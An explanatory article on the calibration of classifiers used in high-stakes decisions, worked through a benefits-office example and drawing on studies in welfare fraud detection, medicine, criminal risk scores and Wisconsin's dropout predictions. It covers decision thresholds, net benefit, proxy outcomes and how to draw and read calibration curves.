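# Calibration curves and uncertainty estimates for deployed classifiers in high-stakes decisions

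## What a calibrated score is

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to categories, usually by giving each case a score. Hospitals use classifiers to estimate who may die after an operation, and courts use them to estimate who may commit another offence. The scores often run from 0 to 1, like probabilities, and staff read 0.30 as a 30% chance. This reading is justified if the classifier is calibrated, which means that about 30% of the cases it scores at 0.30 turn out to have the outcome, and the same holds at every other score.

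The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and listed how often it rained in each group. It rained after eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. In 1950 Brier proposed what is now called the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, which gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. Doctors later faced the same question of whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, with models of surgical and intensive-care deaths. Machine learning researchers took up calibration in earnest around 2000, as they looked for ways to turn the raw outputs of their algorithms into usable probabilities.

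### From a claim to a check

A benefits office might have 10,000 claims on its books. One claimant reports her rent, the members of her household and her monthly earnings, which vary. A classifier takes these inputs and returns a score of 30% for the chance that her claim contains an overpayment. The office has set a threshold, the score above which it treats a case differently, at 25%. The right threshold depends on what a wasted check and a missed overpayment cost. Her score is above the threshold, so her claim goes to an inspector, who asks for payslips and either closes the file or finds an overpayment and starts to recover the money.

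France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, describes one such system in its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Each month, the system scores every recipient household using a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Cnaf built the model from 12,000 randomly chosen files. There is no fixed threshold. Inspectors choose from a list sorted from highest score to lowest, also considering other information and travel routes.

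Sources disagree about how far the score determines which files are checked. According to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1% of scores, but under the previous model 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more went twelve months without a check. In its *Mémoire en observations* (2026), filed with other associations at France's highest administrative court, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net argues that calculating the score is itself the decision.

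Suppose inspectors at the invented office check all 10,000 claims and find an overpayment in 1,000 of them. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome, is then 10%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the classifier gives only four different scores.

| Score | Claims | Claims with an overpayment | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,000 | 350 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
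| 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 40% | 500 | 200 | 40% |

This classifier is perfectly calibrated. Formally, it satisfies

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every score p that it gives. X stands for the inputs, f(X) for the score, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the claim contains an overpayment and 0 if it does not. The vertical bar reads "given that". In words: take all the claims with score p, and a share p of them contains an overpayment.

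### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is how well the scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) explains as the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for the four-score classifier is about 0.73, counting ties as half.

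Even a model that ignores its inputs and gives all 10,000 claims a score of 10% is calibrated, because 10% of those claims contain an overpayment. But its AUC is 0.5, so its scores can't help an inspector decide which claims to check first.

Accuracy, the share of cases put in the right category, does not reveal this problem. At a threshold of 25%, the constant model flags no claims and is right about the 9,000 sound ones, so it is 90% accurate. The four-score classifier flags 1,500 claims, 500 of them correctly, and is right about 8,500 claims in all, so it is 85% accurate. The constant model is useless but has the higher accuracy because most claims are sound.

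Scores can also lose their calibration without changing how they rank claims. Halving every score turns 5%, 10%, 30% and 40% into 2.5%, 5%, 15% and 20%. The order of the claims stays the same, and so does the AUC. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because 30% of the claims now scored at 15% contain overpayments. No claim passes the 25% threshold, so the office checks nothing and misses all 1,000 overpayments. An office that worked down the list from the highest score would check claims in the same order as before.

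*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives a more realistic version of this case. It takes one simulated model for an outcome with a 20% base rate and shifts its predictions up or down. One version is well calibrated, one overestimates risk and two underestimate it. All four have an AUC of 0.75.

POSSUM, a surgical risk score from 1991, drew criticism for overestimating deaths among low-risk patients. Its successor, P-POSSUM, kept the same 18 variables but changed their weights. Bedford and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.82 for POSSUM and 0.81 for P-POSSUM, while calibration clearly improved. The comparison is rough because the two medians come from different sets of studies, but an evaluator who looked only at the AUC would have seen no reason to switch.

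Improving a classifier's calibration need not worsen its ranking. If calibrated scores have all been halved, for example, doubling them restores calibration and leaves the ranking unchanged. Some medical researchers believed that a gain in one property required a loss in the other, a view that *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* rejects as a misconception.

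### One person, several calibrated scores

A calibrated score describes a group of cases, so the claimant's own file can't prove the 30% wrong, whether or not it contains an overpayment. Britain's Met Office used to explain its rain forecasts in the same way, in a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues quote: a dry day does not refute an 80% forecast, and the test is whether rain fell on about 80% of a long run of days with that forecast.

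A calibrated risk of 0.3 for death within five years means that about 30 of every 100 people with that score will die in that time, though they may have little else in common. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest a doctor might explain the score as 30 expected deaths among 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient. Calibration alone doesn't support that stronger claim. The constant model's 10%, for example, is correct for the office's claims as a whole but gives the claimant no information about people in her situation.

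Two calibrated models can give the same patient different scores because each groups the patient with different people. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in 1866. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with six patients, three of whom go on to have the event. Suppose a method must split them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this, all with identical calibration and discrimination, and no patient is in the same group in all nine.

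The disagreement can be large in practice. Stern cites a study by Lemeshow and colleagues, who applied two models of intensive-care mortality to 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point, but for 19.8% of patients the two predictions were more than 20 points apart. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

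Models can also give the same patient different scores when they use all the same inputs. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six predictors each time. A logistic regression and a neural network both reached an AUC of 0.84, and the paper describes both as well calibrated. At a threshold of 2%, the regression flagged 98% of the patients with clots, and the network flagged 82%. Some of that gap looks like miscalibration, because about 5% of the patients the network scored below 2% had a clot, so its scores in that range were too low. The intensive-care comparison is therefore better evidence that sound models can give the same person different scores.

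Stern concludes that an individual has no single true risk for a model to find. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) accept that nobody can measure one person's probability, but they show that if two models often disagree, at least one can be improved. Suppose one model's scores average 30% on a group of 600 claims and another's average 10%, and the office checks all 600. If 180 contain an overpayment, the second model is wrong about this group. If 60 do, the first model is wrong, and if 120 do, both are. The office corrects the faulty scores, which lowers their squared error, and looks for the next large group on which the models differ. Roth and colleagues prove that this process ends quickly, with two models that agree on almost everyone.

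Stern's own example supports this. If we number the six patients so that 4, 5 and 6 have the event, one method puts 1, 4 and 5 in the high-risk group, and the other puts 2, 4 and 6 there. Patient 4, whom both methods rate high-risk, has the event, and patient 3, whom both rate low-risk, does not. The methods disagree on the other four patients, two of whom have the event. If each patient stood for a thousand similar ones, combining the two methods would make a better model than either alone.

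The procedure guarantees that the models agree on all but a few people, but the scores they agree on may still be far from the truth. For the people on whom the models still differ, Roth and colleagues suggest more human attention, or giving them the benefit of the doubt by using the more favourable score.

### Chance in the outcome and ignorance in the model

Even with one agreed model, a score of 30% leaves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the outcome. Among claimants with identical entries on the form, some forget to report a pay rise and others remember, and the office could not tell them apart even with another million past claims. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the office had few claims like hers to train it on, the true share among such claims might be 20% or 40%, and more data would narrow the range.

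Riley and colleagues give an example of the second kind. To predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, they fitted one model to data from 40,830 patients and another of the same type to a random 500 of those patients. The small-sample model gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 8% to 58%. The intervals from the full sample were far narrower, but neither model could predict with certainty whether a given patient would live.

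The two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional inputs can reduce the supposedly irreducible part. For example, an office that obtained payslips directly from employers could predict some errors that now seem random. *Position* (2025) points out that researchers also disagree about how to classify the error of a model too simple for its data, because more data won't remove it but a better-suited model would.

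More data does not always reduce ignorance, either. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a case in which all the training data come from one region and the question concerns another. In the extreme version, a single observation from the other region settles the question. Similarly, suppose the benefits office's inspectors have only ever checked employees, and the overpayment rate among the self-employed follows its own pattern. The office would learn nothing about a self-employed claimant from another 100,000 employee files, but it would learn from a modest number of checks on self-employed people.

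### The recorded outcome is a proxy

In the formula for calibration, Y is the recorded outcome, which is a proxy for the outcome that matters. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but their data show who was arrested again. The office wants to know which claims contain an overpayment, but its data show where an inspector found one. A score calibrated to these records estimates the probability of arrest or detection, which can differ from the probability of reoffending or overpayment.

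Arrest records miss many offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) covers violent offences known to police in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders and 29% of rapes. The arrest rate for simple assault was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Suppose 40% of the people released in each city commit one such assault. About 10% of the Memphis group and 22% of the Nashville group will be rearrested, and a classifier perfectly calibrated to rearrest will score the Nashville group about twice as high for the same behaviour.

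*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies this distinction to COMPAS, a risk tool used in Florida, and argues that it is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffence. The direction of such a bias is harder to establish than its existence. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences. But in their own data on violent crime, 56% of offences by white offenders led to arrest, compared with 42% of those by Black offenders, largely because police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall.

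A model that is better at predicting the proxy can be worse at predicting the real outcome. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) simulate arrests and behaviour and find conditions in which a complex model predicts arrest better than a simple one but predicts behaviour worse. Adding neighbourhood as an input could have this effect, since it may reflect where police patrol more than what residents do.

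The benefits office has the same problem. If inspectors find only four in five overpayments, the 1,000 on record represent 1,250 real ones, and a score of 30% that is calibrated to those records corresponds to a true rate of 37.5%. This would be tolerable if inspectors missed the same fraction in every group. But if they miss more among the self-employed, whose earnings are harder to verify, the scores will make self-employed claimants look safer than they are, and a calibration check against the same records won't reveal the error.

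Cnaf avoids a common fault by training its model on randomly selected files, since records of suspicious files alone would misrepresent everyone else. But the model predicts only a narrow outcome, an overpayment of at least 600 euros that lasts at least six months, which 18% of the sampled files contained. This outcome excludes underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the sums corrected by the fund's checks. Because benefits have risen with inflation since 2018 while the 600-euro threshold hasn't changed, the label now includes errors that are smaller in real terms.

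## When a decision depends on the probability itself

The benefits office checks claims that score above 25%, a threshold that follows from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Checking a sound claim costs 100, in inspectors' time and trouble for the claimant. Missing an overpayment costs 300, the amount the office would have gained by finding it, after paying for the check.

If a claim has a probability p of containing an overpayment, checking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × 300. Checking is the cheaper choice when

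p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here a needless check, and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, here a missed overpayment. With C_FP = 100 and C_FN = 300, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 300) = 25%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the office decided that a needless check was as bad as a missed overpayment, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the four-score classifier, whose highest score is 40%, would flag nobody.

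The rule needs the true probability, but the office has only a score. Suppose 2,000 claims score 0.30 and only 22% of them contain an overpayment. The office checks them all. The 1,560 needless checks cost 156,000 and the 440 overpayments bring in 132,000, so the office is 24,000 worse off than if it had left these claims alone:

2,000 × (0.78 × 100 − 0.22 × 300) = 24,000

If the true rate had been 60%, the scores would have had a much larger error, but the office would have lost nothing because checking would still have been the right decision. A wrong score causes a loss here only when the score and the true rate are on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss per claim is then the distance between the true rate and the threshold, multiplied by 400, the sum of the two costs.

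In medicine, the harm from missing a case depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Both thresholds depend on the assumption that the drug cuts risk by the same proportion for everyone, which is often the weakest part of the calculation.

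### Net benefit and decision curves

To judge a whole classifier rather than a single decision, medical statisticians use net benefit. It counts the cases that a classifier correctly flags and subtracts the false alarms, converted into the same unit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 25%, t/(1 − t) is one third, so three needless checks offset the benefit of finding one overpayment. The table applies the formula to the office's 10,000 claims. The "inflated" classifier ranks the claims in the same order as the calibrated one, but it scores the four groups at 12%, 27%, 50% and 60% instead of 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%.

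| Policy | Claims checked | Overpayments found | Needless checks | Net benefit | Gain in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check everybody | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | −0.200 | −600,000 |
| Calibrated scores | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.017 | 50,000 |
| Inflated scores | 3,000 | 650 | 2,350 | −0.013 | −40,000 |

Using the calibrated classifier benefits the office as much as finding 167 overpayments with no needless checks would. With the inflated one, inspectors check another 1,500 claims, only 10% of which contain an overpayment, and the office ends up worse off than if it had checked no claims at all.

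People who weigh the two mistakes differently have different thresholds. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced the method. Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 10% of whom have an aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, using the prediction model is equivalent to sparing about 40 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy without missing a cancer. For a doctor whose threshold is below 2% or 3%, it is better to biopsy everyone.

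The inflated classifier illustrates a general pattern. A model that overestimates risk can do worse than treating no one if the threshold is above the base rate, and a model that underestimates risk can do worse than treating everyone if the threshold is below it. Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, found both patterns in simulations of 500,000 patients each. The harm was smaller when the model ranked patients well or the threshold was close to the base rate. Scores bunched too closely around the base rate lost some benefit but never made a model worse than both treating everyone and treating no one.

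After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that turn out to contain only benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers describe a model that predicts benign tissue, which was fitted to 150 patients in Norway. Among 315 patients in Indiana, it had an AUC of 0.77, but its scores were too extreme. At thresholds up to 15%, it did worse than assuming that every patient's tissue was benign, and between 65% and 90%, it did worse than assuming that no one's was. Recalibration removed both problems, although the improvement may be overstated because the same 315 patients were used for both recalibration and testing.

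Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, point out that a classifier calibrated at every score can't cause this kind of harm. Treatment is then worthwhile on average for every group above the threshold and for none below it. But developers often leave out the evidence a buyer would need. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, appraised 80 studies of prediction models for antibiotic resistance, chosen to favour the better-tested ones. All 80 reported discrimination, but only 23% assessed calibration. Decision curves are also rare among machine-learning models for heart surgery, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*.

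### Calibration at the threshold

Calibration matters most near the decision threshold, because errors far from it don't change any decision. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, prove that, among all versions of a score that keep its ranking, a version has the highest possible net benefit exactly when it is calibrated at the threshold. They therefore designed two recalibration methods that prioritize scores near the threshold, and compared them with the standard method, which fits all scores at once.

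Mishra and colleagues' main case is an American calculator for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Guidelines from 2013 recommend statins above a risk of 7.5%, which implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not. Among 538 Black men in a long-running heart study, the calculator predicted an average risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% had an event. Mishra and colleagues measured net benefit as a share of the maximum, with 1 being a perfect score. The original calculator scored 0.18. Standard recalibration left it at 0.17, and the two new methods raised it to 0.21 and 0.30, after an adjustment for testing on the same men. The better of the two reduced the share of men without an event who would have received statins from 65% to 43%, but it also reduced the share among men with an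 event from 87% to 76%.

Only about 38 of these men had an event, so the 0.30 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.58. In the full group of 4,830 people, standard recalibration already came close to the best achievable result. The simulations provide stronger evidence. For a score that was too low near the threshold and too high elsewhere, standard recalibration on 5,000 cases raised net benefit from 0.43 to 0.46, and both new methods raised it to 0.50.

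### When a ranking is enough

Many agencies check as many cases as their staff can handle instead of applying a threshold. If the benefits office has enough inspectors for 500 checks, it should check the 500 claims most likely to contain an overpayment, so it needs only the order of the claims. Calibrated, halved and inflated scores all lead to the same 500 claims and the same 200 overpayments. If the base rate halved next year but the order stayed the same, the office should still check the top 500, even though every score would be wrong.

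An office in this position should spend its money on a better ranking. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares two models, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.73, for choosing which hospital patients get help to avoid readmission. Both selected roughly the same number of patients, but the first correctly predicted many more readmissions and saved more money.

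Even an office that can vary the number of checks may not need probabilities. Its inspectors could check a random sample of claims at each score, find the score above which at least one claim in four contains an overpayment, and put the cut-off there. If the scores were half what they should be, a cut-off of 12.5% would select the same claims as a 25% threshold on calibrated scores. Mishra and colleagues show that, in general, moving the cut-off on the original score can achieve any net benefit that recalibration can. A cut-off is easy to explain, and an office that labels its scores "priority 1 to 10" avoids suggesting a precision it can't support.

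Both arguments are correct for the decisions they cover. But the random sample used to set the cut-off also checks calibration, though only for scores near that cut-off. When its circumstances change, the office will need the rest of the calibration curve.

Suppose the director can hire inspectors for more than 500 checks. The next 1,000 claims on the list have a 30% chance of an overpayment, so each check gains 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 100 = 20 on average. The 1,500 claims after those have a 10% chance, so each check loses 60 on average. The office should therefore stop at 1,500 checks. The order of the list doesn't show where to stop, because it would be the same if the 1,000 claims after the first 500 contained 30 overpayments instead of 300.

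Rankings also fail when staff merge lists whose scores are calibrated differently, even if each list is in the right order. For example, a national team might take the highest-scoring claims from two offices, one with calibrated scores and one whose scores are half what they should be. A claim from the second office with a 30% chance of an overpayment would score 15% and rank below a claim from the first office with a 20% chance.

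If someone will read a predicted probability, it must also be accurate. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction in their prostate example by ten. A man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and would turn down a biopsy. An inaccurate score could similarly mislead a caseworker who sees it next to a claimant's payslips. Whether caseworkers use accurate scores well is a separate question.

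### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Accurate predictions don't guarantee better outcomes. In 2012 Wisconsin launched a system that predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 inputs, including test scores, family income and school size, and labels about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. The state advises schools to help the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 eighth-graders to study their outcomes.

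The system sorted pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The scores consistently understated the chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues call this error benign because schools use the scores to rank pupils.

Their own figures show that it was not benign for everyone. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80%, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils closer to 0.6. A low score means a high predicted risk, so a school working through the list would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. The merged list had the same problem, but here it occurs within a single system.

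Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped. Pupils just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike except for their label, so a jump in graduation rates there is evidence that the label had an effect. Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

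These intervals include zero, but they also include gains large enough to matter to a school. A gain of five points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design also provides no estimate for pupils far from the cut-off, including those with the worst scores. The study therefore does not demonstrate a benefit, but it does not rule one out.

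Perdomo and colleagues' second result is a stronger challenge to individual scores. They trained one model on all the inputs and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district. From a test set of about 40,000 pupils, they then took the 11% whom each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group. If extra help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for every pupil not already nearly certain to graduate, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates, and the school-level model needs far less personal data.

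Much of the argument depends on that "if". Of the pupils the full model selected, 39% were future dropouts, against 32% for the school-level model, so the full model would do better if help worked best for those at the highest risk. It is also plausible that help works better for pupils at lower risk. The pupils chosen by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have needed less help to graduate. But that model overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

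Perdomo and colleagues conclude that identifying the Wisconsin pupils who needed help was fairly easy, but finding help that works was the state's main difficulty. Five schools out of more than 500 accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader criticism in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They object to any system that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages and studied eight of them, including a lender's credit model, a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and COMPAS. They raise seven objections and argue that all seven apply to all eight systems.

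Better calibration would help with one of the seven problems, which is that the people a model is trained on often differ from the people it is used to assess. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about detention before trial, was developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The thresholds are badly wrong there, and courts detain too many people. Local data would reveal the error.

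The other objections would apply even to a perfectly calibrated score. The most important is that a prediction does not show whom an action would help. A student may be likely to drop out because their family is moving to another city, which tutoring won't change. The action can also alter the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail, set because of a high risk score, can make reoffending more likely. Further objections are that the recorded outcome is a proxy, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that people learn to game the inputs, and that those affected can't effectively challenge the result. For example, when a fault in the Allegheny tool produced wrong risk scores, the families under investigation had no way of knowing.

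Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular one is not harmful. They suggest simpler rules as one alternative. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States prioritized groups such as health workers and older people. This let the public debate the order and individuals tell roughly when their turn would come, which personal risk scores would not have allowed.

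One reply is that some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so one only needs to know the chance of rain. Their practical example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within the year. Denying surgery to the riskiest 10% of patients would avert 10,512 futile operations and postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that about 80% of these decisions would be wrong. But the threshold rule shows that the error rate isn't enough to judge the policy without knowing how bad each kind of error is. The policy is justified if a futile operation is at least 3.7 times as bad as a postponed one, even before counting the patients who would be operated on instead. Their stronger objection is that the model treats all patients with the same risk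 of death as if they would benefit equally from surgery.

The evidence for the general claim is also uneven. In more than half of the 56 pairings of system and objection, it is partial or circumstantial, often because the developer discloses little. For a life-insurance model, the evidence is partial or circumstantial for all seven objections. Wisconsin's system predicted a social outcome fairly well, contrary to one of the objections, though it also illustrates the gap between predicting an outcome and helping the people concerned.

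*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without a developed theory of what makes power legitimate. Wang and colleagues deliberately adopt no such theory, and claim only that a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. They acknowledge that bureaucratic rules and human judgement also have failings, and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. Their position is close to the case-by-case approach of Coston and Kawakami (2022), who propose questions for an agency to answer before it builds a predictive tool in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*.

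The benefits office's classifier falls just outside the definition of predictive optimization, because any overpayment has already happened when the inspector opens the file, and the check can't change that. The office's decision is therefore more like deciding whether to carry an umbrella than like decisions about bail or tutoring. The office still has to decide how much a needless check harms a claimant, and if it gets that wrong, its threshold will be wrong too.

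## Drawing a calibration curve and measuring the error

Whether the office gains or loses money by checking claims with a given score depends on how many of them contain an overpayment, which it can learn only from past outcomes. A calibration curve plots those outcomes against the scores. Suppose the office has replaced its four-score classifier with one that can give any score between 0 and 1. To draw the curve, an analyst would:

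1. collect recent claims that played no part in building the classifier, each with its score and the result of a check;
2. sort the claims by score and divide them into groups;
3. calculate each group's mean score and the share of its claims that contained an overpayment;
4. plot the share (vertical axis) against the mean score (horizontal axis), and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal;
5. add an interval around each point and a histogram of the scores under the plot.

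Collecting the claims takes the most care. The office can't rely on its ordinary records, because inspectors rarely open a file that scores below 25% unless something makes them suspicious, and the files they do open may contain more overpayments than others with the same score. The office therefore has to check a random sample at every score. Because high scores are rare, it can sample them more heavily without changing the share of overpayments at a given score. Any average over all claims must then weight each score group by its true size.

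Suppose inspectors check 10,000 randomly chosen claims from a new year, with these results:

| Claims | Mean score | Overpayments found | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.08 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 440 | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 360 | 0.36 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| 700 | 0.70 | 364 | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

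### Reading the curve

All five points lie below the diagonal, so the classifier overpredicts at every level. Its scores add up to 2,340 expected overpayments, but inspectors found 1,674. The ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E) is 0.72. A ratio above 1 would mean underprediction.

The 2,000 claims with a mean score of 0.30 match the group on which the office lost 24,000 in an earlier example. A straight line from this group's point on the curve to the next point reaches an observed share of 25% at a score of about 0.34. So the office loses money on average when it checks claims that score between 0.25 and 0.34.

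Overprediction has the same effect in medicine. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two calculators of ten-year heart risk that researchers tested on 2 million British patients. The calculators had almost equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. But at a treatment threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated one would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the one that overpredicted would select 206.

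*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of underprediction by ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its calibration curve was almost entirely above the diagonal and its O/E was 1.23. Despite this miscalibration, using ADNEX to decide who should have advanced surgery had a higher net benefit than giving it to all the women or to none, at every threshold doctors considered reasonable (5% to 40%).

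Scores can also be right on average but too close to 0 and 1. The curve is then flatter than the diagonal, above it at low scores and below it at high ones. Overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data, often causes this. Scores that are too close to the base rate produce a curve steeper than the diagonal.

The calibration slope measures the spread of the scores. An analyst converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression to the outcomes:

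ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here q is the fitted probability of an overpayment and b is the slope. A slope of 1 means the scores have the right spread. A lower slope means they are too extreme, and a higher one means they are not extreme enough. The analyst gets the calibration intercept by fixing b at 1 and fitting only a. The ideal intercept is 0, while a negative value means overprediction and a positive value means underprediction.

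If every claim had its group's mean score, the office's classifier would have an intercept of −0.58 and a slope of 0.88. The slope describes the error that remains after correcting for the average, so it can be below 1 even though the lowest scores are too high. Shifting all the log-odds down by 0.58 turns the five mean scores into 4.7%, 19.4%, 36.0%, 56.7% and 83.5%. The observed shares are 5%, 22%, 36%, 52% and 70%, so the low scores are now slightly too low and the high ones clearly too high.

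The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for predicting blocked coronary arteries that had both faults. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so it overpredicted and its scores were too extreme. Yet 44% of the Innsbruck patients had the disease, so someone who compared only the two base rates would have expected the model to underpredict.

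### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues arrange these checks in a hierarchy. Mean calibration requires only that the average score equal the base rate. Weak calibration also requires a slope of 1. Moderate calibration requires the whole curve to lie on the diagonal, which is what "calibrated" usually means. Strong calibration requires the score to match the observed frequency for every combination of inputs.

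A classifier can meet one level of calibration and fail the next. If the office replaced its scores with the values from the fitted regression, the new scores would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. But the top group would score about 78%, when only 70% of its claims contain an overpayment, because the regression fits a straight line on the log-odds scale and the office's points do not lie on one.

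The constant model that gives every claim the base rate is moderately but not strongly calibrated. No office could verify strong calibration directly, because almost every claimant has a different combination of rent, household and earnings, so there is no group of identical claims in which to count overpayments. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian. Auditors can partly check for it by drawing separate curves for particular groups of people.

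### How many cases a curve needs

In the top group, 210 of 300 claims (70%) contained an overpayment, with a 95% interval of 65% to 75%. If the office had checked only 30 such claims and found 21 overpayments, the share would still be 70%, but the interval would run from 52% to 83%. Since the group's mean score is 90%, the classifier could then be overestimating the share by anywhere from 7 to 38 points.

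Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, using a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated and drew 100 calibration curves, each from a new sample of 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. For predictions below 5%, they ranged from about 0% to 30%. A hospital that ran one such study could easily have concluded that a perfectly calibrated model was badly miscalibrated.

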